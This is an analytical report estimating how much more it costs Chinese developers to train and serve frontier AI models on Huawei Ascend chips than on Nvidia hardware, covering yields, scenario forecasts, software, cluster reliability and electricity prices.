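Patel's forecast, which Low and colleagues cite, could be right without lowering chip costs by 2030. ASML's own machines were pre-commercial for 13 years.

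Chinese DUV machines are much closer. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that a state-backed company has started manufacturing them. The first five immersion systems are in factory trials, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Low and colleagues expect machines good enough for 7 nm to enter large-scale use only in the mid-2030s, while Patel expects fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. Domestic machines would protect SMIC from tighter controls and let it expand, but its chips would still need all the extra DUV steps.

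### A forecast for 2026, 2028 and 2030

The forecast has three scenarios. In the first, SMIC learns slowly and Huawei falls a generation behind its roadmap. In the second, SMIC learns quickly and Huawei keeps to its schedule. The third adds a breakthrough in stacking or EUV by 2030. All figures are for mid-year.

The same-node penalty compares the cost of a working 400 mm² die from SMIC and from TSMC's similar process:

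Same-node penalty = (SMIC's wafer cost ÷ TSMC's) × (TSMC's yield ÷ SMIC's)

| Input | Slow learning | Fast learning | Breakthrough | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's defects per cm² in 2026 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Epoch AI's assumption for a phone chip |
| Time for SMIC's defects to halve | 4 years | 18 months | 18 months | Assumption |
| TSMC's defects per cm² | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 | The 90% industry norm |
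| Wafer cost ratio in 2026, 2028 and 2030 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 (1.1 with EUV) | Assumption |
| Stacks that survive bonding | – | – | 80% | Assumption |

The 18-month figure is roughly the pace implied by TD Cowen's estimates of SMIC's 7 nm yields from 2023 to 2025. The slow scenario allows for the usual slowdown in yield learning and for the engineers that N+4 will need. SMIC's defect density stops falling when it reaches TSMC's.

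The frontier penalty compares the price of peak speed on 4-bit numbers. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, it starts at 3.4. It then changes with each side's progress:

Frontier penalty = 3.4 × leader's gain in speed per dollar ÷ Huawei's gain in speed per dollar

| Input | Slow learning | Fast learning | Breakthrough | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's yearly gain in speed per dollar | 32% | 32% | 32% | Long-run trend |
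| Newest Ascend in use in 2028 | 960 | 960 | 960 | Roadmap |
| Newest Ascend in use in 2030 | 970 | 980 | 990 | Roadmap, one generation late if slow |
| Price rise for each doubling of speed | 70% | 30% | 30% | Assumption |

Nvidia's prices suggest the lower figure for the price rise. An H100 cost six times as much as a P100 and was about 100 times as fast, so the price rose by about 30% for each doubling of speed. But Nvidia benefited from better manufacturing processes. If Huawei has to use almost twice as much silicon and memory for each doubling, 70% is more realistic. The breakthrough scenario assumes that the 990 is twice as fast as the 980.

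In the fast scenario, for example, Huawei doubles the speed of its accelerators three times by 2030. Each doubling raises speed per dollar by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.3, or 1.54, for a total gain of 3.6. The leader's speed per dollar rises by a factor of 3.0 in four years, so the penalty falls to 3.4 × 3.0 ÷ 3.6, or 2.8.

| Penalty | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-node, slow learning | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
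| Same-node, fast learning | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Same-node, breakthrough | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 with stacking, 1.1 with EUV |
| Frontier, slow learning | 3.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Frontier, fast learning | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Frontier, breakthrough | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The same-node penalty falls in every scenario. It is higher with stacking than with fast learning alone because failed bonds waste good dies. The frontier penalty rises until 2028 even with fast learning, because Huawei will have only one new generation in use by then. After that, it falls only if Huawei delivers a faster chip every year.

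The breakthrough is unlikely by mid-2030 because it requires Huawei to be producing the 990 in volume by then, and Huawei plans to introduce the 990 only that year. EUV could have a similar effect, because N3P's density would double the number of transistors in the same area, but Chinese factories would need to be using EUV machines in volume by about 2029. A frontier penalty between 3 and 7 in 2030 is therefore more plausible than one below 2.

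Changing one input at a time in the fast scenario shows which matter most:

| Change | Frontier penalty in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Price rises by 70% per doubling instead of 30% | 6.3 |
| The 950DT's September 2026 markup persists | 5.2 |
| Leader gains 49% a year, as in 2023–2025 | 4.6 |
| Huawei is one generation late | 4.3 |
| SMIC's yields improve slowly | 2.8 |

The price of larger accelerators matters most. It depends partly on engineering, such as how much silicon and memory Huawei needs for each doubling, and partly on how much profit Huawei and its suppliers can make. The September quote for the 950DT was $37,255, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $20,000. That markup would raise the starting penalty to 6.3 and, if it lasted, the slow scenario's 2030 penalty to almost 14.

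Slow yield learning would add only about $550 to a price of roughly $44,000, even if a 980 needs seven times as much logic silicon as a 950. However, the model does not account for how poor yields could limit supply and so keep the markup high.

These penalties apply to arithmetic. Huawei compares better on work that depends on memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's prices, the 950DT and the B300 offer the same bandwidth per dollar in 2026. The B300 has twice the bandwidth of a 950DT, and Epoch AI's median estimate for the Rubin Ultra in 2028 is 2.2 times what Huawei plans for the 970. The gap in bandwidth per chip may therefore hardly change if Chinese memory makers can supply the much faster HBM the 970 needs.

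## The price of training a frontier model

Developers pay for more than chips when they train a model, and they never get a chip's full rated speed. At recent prices, a large training run on well-tuned Huawei chips costs almost four times as much as the same run on Nvidia's B300. That ratio can fall below 2 or rise above 10, depending on the number format and the quality of the software.

### What the hardware penalty multiplies

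Worse chips affect each part of a training bill differently.

| Part of the bill | Effect of worse chips |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | Rises with the price per unit of useful speed |
| Servers and networking | Rises with the number of chips |
| Energy | Rises with the power used per unit of computation |
| Experiments | Rises about as much as the final run |
| Failed runs | Each one costs more, and unfamiliar hardware causes more of them |
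| Staff | Pay stays the same, but moving software to new chips takes extra engineers |

Computation typically makes up 58% of the total cost at the leading AI companies. At that share, if computation costs 3.7 times as much, the total cost is 2.6 times as high.

Slow chips cost extra even at a fair price. IFP, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, worked this out for the B30A, a proposed export version of the B300 with half the speed at a little under half the price. A developer needs two B30As to replace one B300, and therefore twice as much networking. The servers cost 1.1 times as much and the electricity 0.8 times as much. Servers account for 71% of the cost of a typical training cluster, networking for 19% and energy for 10%, so the total is:

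0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The B30A cluster costs 24% more, and most of the difference comes from networking.

### One run on four chips

The example below prices a training run of 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that every chip runs continuously for four years, about as long as developers use leading chips for frontier training, and that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour everywhere. The totals exclude buildings and staff.

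IFP estimates that a server with eight B300s costs $530,000, or about $66,000 per chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives rental prices that imply an H200 server costs 55% as much. For the 910C, the example starts with the $8 million that ChinaTalk reported for a system of 384 chips and adds Huawei's price rise of $3,000 per chip during 2026. The 950DT has the same server costs as the 910C, but the chip itself, at the September price, is much more expensive. The example follows IFP's method in assuming that every chip needs the same amount of networking.

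| | B300 | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | FP8 | 16-bit | FP8 |
| Rated speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 4,500 | 2,000 | 752 | 1,000 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Server cost per chip | $66,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | $45,000 |
| Networking per chip | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Electricity per chip | $6,600 | $4,500 | $5,300 | $5,300 |
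| Chips needed for a 100-day run | 64,000 | 145,000 | 453,000 | 340,000 |
| Cost of the run | $0.40 billion | $0.58 billion | $1.47 billion | $1.59 billion |
| Penalty | 1 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The 40% utilisation for Nvidia's chips is an assumption. The 34% comes from the best published result on the 910C, and the 950DT may do better or worse.

The networking figure is the most doubtful input for the Ascend chips, because a slower chip needs less bandwidth and the price of Huawei's system already includes the links between its 384 chips. If networking spending is halved, the 910C's penalty falls from 3.7 to 3.0.

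A Chinese developer would probably run out of chips before it ran out of money. The run would need more than half as many 910Cs as all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025, or more 950DTs than the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Spreading the run over a year would cut the number of chips by almost three-quarters but delay the model by nine months.

### A year of research computing

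The final run is only part of what a developer spends on computation. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) put the final run of a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars, and the full cost, including earlier runs and experiments, at around $100 million. Both costs have since risen a great deal. IFP thinks most of the computation leading developers use to build models now goes into internal research.

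If the run in the table is a fifth of a developer's research computing for the year, that year's computing costs $2 billion on B300s and $7.3 billion on 910Cs. A Chinese developer with $2 billion to spend on 910Cs could still afford the final run, but the remaining $530 million would pay for just 9% of the experiments a rival could run on B300s with the same budget.

The price of one model can therefore make a constrained developer look closer to its rivals than it is. However, many experiments fit on small groups of chips, so a developer can run them on whatever hardware it has and save its largest linked cluster for the final run.

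### How the number format changes the penalty

Lower-precision arithmetic speeds up the B300 more than it does Huawei's chips. The B300 runs twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit arithmetic, and three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The 910C does not natively support FP8, so it gains no speed from either format. In the table, each chip uses the lowest precision it supports, down to the one in the first column, and all other assumptions are unchanged.

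| Lowest precision used | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.5 | 1.8 | – |
| FP8 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| FP4 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 6.0 |

This explains why some estimates seem to conflict. IFP found that the H200 offers only 16% more processing per dollar than the 910C, assuming both chips can use 8-bit numbers. When the H200 trains in FP8 and the 910C has to use 16-bit arithmetic, the H200's advantage in the example is about 2.5-fold.

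For 2026, the FP8 row is probably the most realistic. IFP reported in December 2025 that FP8 was the leading format for training and that no company was known to have trained a flagship model at Blackwell's full FP4 speed. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that cannot train in 4 bits. OpenAI had used FP4 for its GPT-OSS model, but mixed it with higher precisions, so the calculations still ran at FP8 speed. Nvidia had trained a small model of 12 billion parameters in its own FP4 format with little loss of quality.

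Earlier formats took three to four years to spread. If FP4 training spreads too, the penalty will rise for every chip in the table, even if prices don't change. The assumed 40% utilisation is too high for FP4, because faster arithmetic doesn't reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data. The penalties in the last row are therefore upper estimates.

### Why software matters so much

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, is about twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code.

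Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but, even with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. A failure like this is hard to express as a cost penalty, because DeepSeek paid for the engineers and the chips' time, and lost time itself, without getting a model.

A later project went better. In June 2026 a team from Huawei and three Shenzhen institutions refined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, as Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026). DeepSeek was not part of the team. The team did post-training, which adjusts a finished model for particular tasks and needs far less computation than training one from scratch.

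The project's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), gives a utilisation of 11.67% with the publicly available training recipe. Communication between chips took up 52% of the time the chips spent running programs. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the team had initially split the model's layers across four processors, which then had to keep exchanging results.

One operation, part of the model's method for selecting which earlier text to consult, took 17% of the computing time. While it ran, the arithmetic units were busy less than 10% of the time, because the chip was mostly moving data and calculating where it was stored. One training step also launched more than 200,000 small programs, 58% of which finished in under 20 millionths of a second. Starting so many programs and passing data between them wasted time.

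The team split the layers across fewer processors, overlapped communication with calculation, and merged many of the small programs. It also built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest ones. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, nearly three times the starting level, on the same chips.

In the worked example, that improvement cuts the cost of the 910C run from $4.3 billion to $1.47 billion and the penalty from 10.7 to 3.7. No plausible gain in SMIC's yield would save as much per accelerator. But the team tuned its software for one model, and may have to repeat much of that work for a new design. The result also comes from post-training on a fairly small cluster, so utilisation could be lower in a long run on tens of thousands of chips.

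Raw arithmetic speed seems to be a smaller problem. Blablová and Rahman cite DeepSeek tests in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, which they calculate is 80% of the 910C's theoretical limit. However, they apply the 60% to the H100's theoretical speed. Applying it to the speed the H100 reaches in practice gives 420 to 450 trillion operations a second, or a little under 60% of the 910C's limit. Either estimate is well above 34%, so much of the loss must occur in communication and data movement during real training.

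### The largest runs on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have long preferred foreign hardware. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% used Western chips for training, and the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese ones, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out only in January 2024. By mid-2026 more laboratories were trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

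The best documented large run is China Telecom's. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes training a model with 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each word fragment (token), on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. At rated speeds, these chips match about 6,200 H100s, which is somewhat less computing power than the cluster that trained GPT-4 had. If China Telecom counts each of a 910C's two dies as a separate device, as the Shenzhen team apparently did, its cluster has half that computing power.

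China Telecom published speed-ups but no utilisation figure for the run. In tests on 1,024 processors, changes to how the model was divided and updated cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 28.9 seconds, and a scheduling change then cut it to 24.5 seconds.

These figures give a rough estimate of processor utilisation. Each step processed 16 documents of 262,144 tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, which comes to 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP per step, or 17 trillion FLOP per second for each processor. That is 2% of a 910C's rated speed, or 5% if each processor is a single die. The estimate leaves out searching and reading such long documents, which took about 64% of the computing time in the forward pass of one layer. Real utilisation was therefore higher, and it should be higher still in ordinary pretraining on shorter documents.

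Meituan has trained a larger model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0, without Nvidia hardware, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*. Together with China Telecom's run, this is good evidence that Chinese developers can now complete large training runs on domestic chips, but it doesn't show that those runs are cheap.

Some of the software costs should fall as developers share their work. In September 2026 Huawei released the code for pretraining and refining its openPangu-2.0 model (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). Other companies can adapt that code instead of solving the same problems again. Computing power is still scarce, though. In December 2026 the founder of MiniMax gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest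 constraint in building it (Chi and Xu, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, 2026).

### Failures in large clusters

A training job usually has to stop when one of its parts fails, so the risk of a stoppage grows with the number of parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 processors, the first network link fails within half an hour if each link lasts five years on average. That time is five years divided by the number of links.

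For the worked example, the same calculation gives a link failure about every 41 minutes with 64,000 B300s and every 6 minutes with 453,000 Ascend 910Cs. Chips, memory and software also fail. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures on the company's training platform in three months, or about 480 a day in total.

The cost of failures during training depends on how quickly the job restarts. If a job fails after every ten hours of work and takes two and a half hours to recover, it loses 20% of its time. If recovery takes ten minutes, it loses less than 2%, plus any work done since the last saved copy.

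Operators can learn to recover from failures faster. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new and immature type. In March 2025, staff restarted failed jobs by hand, which took 2.52 hours on average. By July, software found the faults and restarted the jobs in under ten minutes. This improvement suggests that unreliable hardware need not add much to the cost of training for long, at least in a cluster of this size. With several hundred thousand chips, even a ten-minute recovery would take longer than the time between failures, so the job would have to keep running while parts of it were down.

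### The tenfold forecast of 2024

In March 2024 CNAS forecast that a developer limited to older, export-compliant chips would pay roughly ten times as much for training by 2027. The forecast assumed that export controls would stay at the same technical threshold and be as effective as possible.

CNAS extended existing trends, in which the computation used for the largest models doubled about every 7 months and their cost about every 10 months. These rates imply that computation per dollar doubled about every 23 months. A developer with frozen hardware misses those gains, so its cost penalty doubles at the same rate. At that pace, the penalty reaches tenfold after about six and a half years, which fits a developer whose chips match the best available in 2020 or 2021.

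IFP's method and data allow a rough check of CNAS's forecast. When CNAS wrote, Nvidia's best chip for the Chinese market was the H20. Matching one B300 server in FP8 takes about 15 eight-chip H20 servers, which cost around $150,000 each. With the same weighting as for the B30A, the H20 cluster costs 6.4 times as much as the B300 cluster. If the leaders' computation per dollar grows by 32% a year from the end of 2025, this penalty reaches 10 times in mid-2027. Networking accounts for nearly half of the 6.4, so the estimate could be well off, but the forecast looks reasonable given its assumptions.

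Its conditions did not hold, because Chinese developers got better chips through smuggling, renting abroad and the H200 licences. The comparison with export-compliant chips also left out Huawei's chips, which improved. A well-prepared developer pays 3.7 times as much on the 910C, so the H20 no longer determines the cost penalty.

Nvidia's halt to licensed sales and the new rule on renting have moved the controls closer to what CNAS assumed. A developer could still face a penalty near 10 if it runs untuned software on Ascend chips or competes with rivals that train in FP4.

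### Importing, smuggling and renting

If a developer can use the foreign sources in the table below, chips from any of them are cheaper than Huawei's. The rental prices are IFP's medians from late 2025, which were $41.24 an hour for a server with eight B300s and $22.58 for one with eight H200s.

| Source of computation | Cost of 10^27 FLOP | Penalty | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
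| Bought B30As | $0.49 billion | 1.2 | The US refused to allow sales |
| Bought H200s | $0.58 billion | 1.5 | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rented B300s | $0.80 billion | 2.0 | New licence rule for large clusters |
| Rented H200s | $0.98 billion | 2.5 | New licence rule for large clusters |
| Ascend 910C | $1.47 billion | 3.7 | Limited by memory |

IFP rounds the first two penalties to 20% and 50% extra. Renting looks expensive because the rent also covers the building, idle time and the owner's profit. An American developer that rents its chips pays those costs too, so the penalty for renting B300s would be close to 1 compared with that developer.

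Smuggled chips have no reliable public price. In the example, a smuggled B300 server would be a better buy than 910Cs at up to about 4.7 times its normal price, and an H200 server at up to about 3.5 times, so smugglers can charge very large markups and still find customers. The main limit on smuggling is quantity. IFP cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, fewer than the 145,000 H200s the example run would need.

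The average penalty is the penalty for each source, weighted by that source's share of the computation. It is lower than the domestic penalty because developers use several sources. The shares below are invented, and the second column shows what might happen if the new rule removes most rented capacity.

| Source | Penalty | Share with renting | Share after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 3.7 | 40% | 60% |
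| H200s | 1.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Rented B300s | 2.0 | 30% | 10% |
| **Average penalty** | | **2.5** | **2.9** |

Developers can further lower the penalty on training by choosing which chips to reserve for it. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, have said they plan to keep their Nvidia chips for training and serve models on Huawei's.

The average describes a year's computing better than a single large run, which needs one block of linked chips and cannot easily combine Ascends in China with rented B300s in Malaysia. It also reflects the chips a developer already has. A developer that wants to expand in 2027 will have to buy mostly from Huawei and its domestic competitors, and will pay the full domestic penalty on the added computation.

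## The price of serving a frontier model

Serving a model depends more on memory bandwidth than training does, and Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. At September 2026 prices, generating an answer on an Ascend 910C costs about 1.3 times as much as on Nvidia's B300, if software uses both chips equally well. Processing the prompt costs 1.6 to 4.7 times as much, depending on the number format. Cheap electricity hardly changes these ratios. A Chinese developer's token prices are a poor guide to its costs, because they also reflect how scarce its chips are.

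### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The chip can process thousands of tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it loads part of the model from memory, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to reload the model's parameters and the key-value (KV) cache, a stored record of the conversation. It does little arithmetic on each byte it loads, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

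Operators make decode cheaper by answering many users in one batch. The chip then loads the parameters once and produces a token for every user. Each user still needs a separate cache, so the savings shrink as the batch grows:

Decode speed = batch size × achieved bandwidth ÷ (parameters + batch size × cache per user)

Cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time busy)

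A chip's hourly cost is the total cost of the chip, its share of the server and network, and its electricity, divided by its working life in hours. With the four-year costs from the training example, an Ascend 950DT costs $1.95 an hour. Suppose it is always busy, achieves half of its 4 TB/s bandwidth, and holds 40 GB of parameters plus 0.5 GB of cache for each user.

| Batch size | Time per token | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
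|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 49 | $10.96 |
| 8 | 22 ms | 364 | $1.49 |
| 32 | 28 ms | 1,143 | $0.47 |
| 128 | 52 ms | 2,462 | $0.22 |

Batching cuts the cost 50-fold in this example, but each user waits more than twice as long for every token. If the chip is busy only half the time, all the costs double.

### Which chip suits which stage

The table below compares five chips using the same four-year costs. It assumes that the 950PR needs the same server parts and network as the 950DT and that every chip reaches the same share of its rated speed.

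| | B300 | H200 | 910C | 950DT | 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $2.59 | $1.67 | $1.35 | $1.95 | $1.22 |
| 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Prefill penalty at 8 bits | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Prefill penalty at each chip's lowest precision | 1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Decode penalty | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

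The 950DT has a small penalty for decode and a large one for prefill. The 950PR's decode penalty is slightly larger than its prefill penalty at 8 bits. Both chips have the same logic dies, so the difference comes entirely from their memory and price.

This is why Huawei, as Epoch AI explains, puts its more plentiful, slower memory in the 950PR for prefill and saves scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode. For a workload whose two stages would cost the same on B300s, the penalty is about 2.5 if everything runs on 950DTs, 2.2 if everything runs on 950PRs, and 1.8 if each chip runs its own stage.

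Huawei claims that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 (Uko, 2026, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). But the H20 has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth, so the claim probably applies to prefill or a workload dominated by it.

The 910C does better at serving than at training because serving can use 8-bit integers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The loss of quality seems small. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 came close to the accuracy of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

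IFP similarly estimated that the H200 nearly matches Blackwell chips on cost for many serving workloads, but that Blackwell has up to a fivefold advantage on the workloads that suit it best. Nvidia advertises a 30-fold advantage, but that figure is per chip and doesn't account for price. It also depends on using 4-bit models on Blackwell and 8-bit models on the H200, and on a workload that needs Blackwell's larger network.

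The penalties in the table could be too high because the hourly costs include $18,000 per chip for a network designed for training. If serving needed none of that network, the 910C's decode penalty would disappear. The penalties could also be too low if Huawei's software leaves its chips idle more often.

### What Huawei measured on CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that any chip can read another's memory. This suits models such as DeepSeek's, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. With the experts spread over hundreds of chips, each chip holds fewer parameters and has more room for users' caches.

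Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, served the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on this system. Each 910C processed 5,655 input tokens a second in prefill and generated 1,943 output tokens a second in decode. Both figures are about 90% of published results for the H100, though in the decode tests the H100 ran larger batches and took slightly longer per token. At $1.35 an hour per chip, the 910C would cost $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.19 per million output tokens if the chips were always busy.

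Faster answers cost much more. Zuo and colleagues reduced the batch size to meet stricter limits on the time per token:

| Time per token | Batch size per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 ms | 96 | 1,943 | $0.19 |
| 25 ms | 24 | 974 | $0.39 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 538 | $0.70 |

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) later reported 2,400 tokens a second per chip at 50 ms. Both systems guess one token ahead to save time, and about half of the improvement comes from the later test assuming that 90% of these guesses were correct, compared with 70% in the earlier test. The later test also used shorter conversations.

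The team also describes a typical production workload, averaging 13,000 input tokens and 2,100 output tokens. Huawei gave half of the 16 servers to prefill and half to decode, so prefill is a substantial cost even though each token costs less to read than to write. Huawei Cloud also runs some prefill on the older 910B, which frees 910Cs for decode. Reusing stored caches saves more. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, prefill ran 2.3 times as fast when 90% of the prompt had already been processed for an earlier request.

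Outside Huawei, results can be much worse. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 devices. Total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and then fell, and at six streams each ran roughly five times slower. Yu had to patch Huawei's software in 12 places and turn off several features that increase speed. These are rough observations from one server and one software version, so they can't support a general cost estimate, but they suggest that a buyer without Huawei's engineers should not expect 1,943 tokens a second.

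### CloudMatrix against Nvidia's rack

Huawei compared its results with the H100 and H800, not with Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. For that comparison there are only rated speeds and estimated power, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* sets side by side:

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
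| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Watts per teraflop | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| Watts per TB/s | 252 | 455 | 1.8 |

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the power ratio slightly higher, at 4.1. Either way, Huawei gets a faster system by using many more chips and much more power. Part of the power goes to the network, which needs 6,912 optical transceivers because its cables run between 16 racks.

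Linking so many chips also adds delay. In the xDeepServe test, sending tokens to the right experts and collecting the results took about 36% of each decode step. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and the longest of these exchanges took up to ten times as long as the shortest.

### The larger SuperPoDs

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 chips. The 1,024-chip version that Huawei showed at the 2026 World AI Conference is rated at 1 exaflop (1,000 petaflops) on 8-bit numbers, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶然, 2026). About 220 Nvidia B300s, or three racks, have the same rated speed.

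TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use by September. Huawei planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud from 30 September in China and from 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

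It is still unclear how these systems perform for customers, because the public figures are specifications. They do not include tokens per second on a real model, power use under load or failure rates. According to Epoch AI, Huawei also does not publish how much data can cross the whole network at once or how fast two distant chips can communicate.

Those network figures matter more than they did for CloudMatrix, where all 384 chips can communicate at full speed at once. The SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but traffic to a distant pod passes through shared links that may be congested. Spreading experts over thousands of chips will therefore work well only if the software keeps most traffic local.

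### Can cheap electricity cancel the penalty?

Cheap power cannot offset the higher cost of using 910Cs, because electricity is too small a part of the total. Matching one B300's memory bandwidth takes two and a half 910Cs. Over four years, the 910Cs cost $105,000 with servers and networking, compared with $84,000 for the B300, and use about twice as much electricity.

The table assumes $0.09 per kilowatt-hour in the United States and $0.06 in China, with a subsidy that halves the Chinese price. The last column compares the 910Cs at each price with a B300 that runs on American power.

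| Electricity price | Energy's share of cost, B300 | Energy's share of cost, 910Cs | Decode penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.09 (US) | 6.6% | 10.2% | 1.30 |
| $0.06 (China) | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.26 |
| $0.03 (China, subsidised) | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.21 |
| Free | 0% | 0% | 1.17 |

Free power would still leave a penalty of 1.17. It would close the gap only if the American operator paid about $0.32 per kilowatt-hour. With power at the Chinese price of $0.06, a 22% hardware subsidy would close the gap. The 950DT is further from parity, with a decode penalty of 1.5 that free power would reduce only to 1.4.

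If a 910C draws its share of CloudMatrix's 559 kW, generating a million tokens uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs about two cents at the US electricity price. The new optical units in Huawei's planned 960 supernode save more than 550 kW across 4,096 chips, or about 134 watts per chip. At the Chinese electricity price, that saves $280 per chip over four years, which is useful but small compared with the price of an accelerator.

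China's main advantage is plentiful power. Patel and colleagues point out that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid, and they argue that a shortage of chips limits Chinese AI more than a shortage of power does. Chinese operators can therefore install inefficient chips without waiting for grid connections, and keep old chips running longer. Once operators have recovered the price of a chip, electricity is a large part of its running cost, so halving the electricity price lowers that cost considerably.

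### What DeepSeek and Anthropic charge

In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the peak-time prices of its V4 models more than fourfold. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, compares these prices with the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.

| Model | Old price per million output tokens | Off-peak price | Peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
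| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | – | $50 | $50 |

The peak price applies for seven hours a day in Beijing, three in the morning from 9 a.m. and four in the afternoon from 2 p.m., according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). Jin's *DeepSeek снова меняет цены после недавнего повышения в 11 раз* (2026) reports that DeepSeek soon exempted weekends. A customer who uses V4-Pro evenly through the week therefore pays about $2.40 on average, or 5% of Fable 5's price. The gap was similar in early 2025, when DeepSeek charged roughly 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

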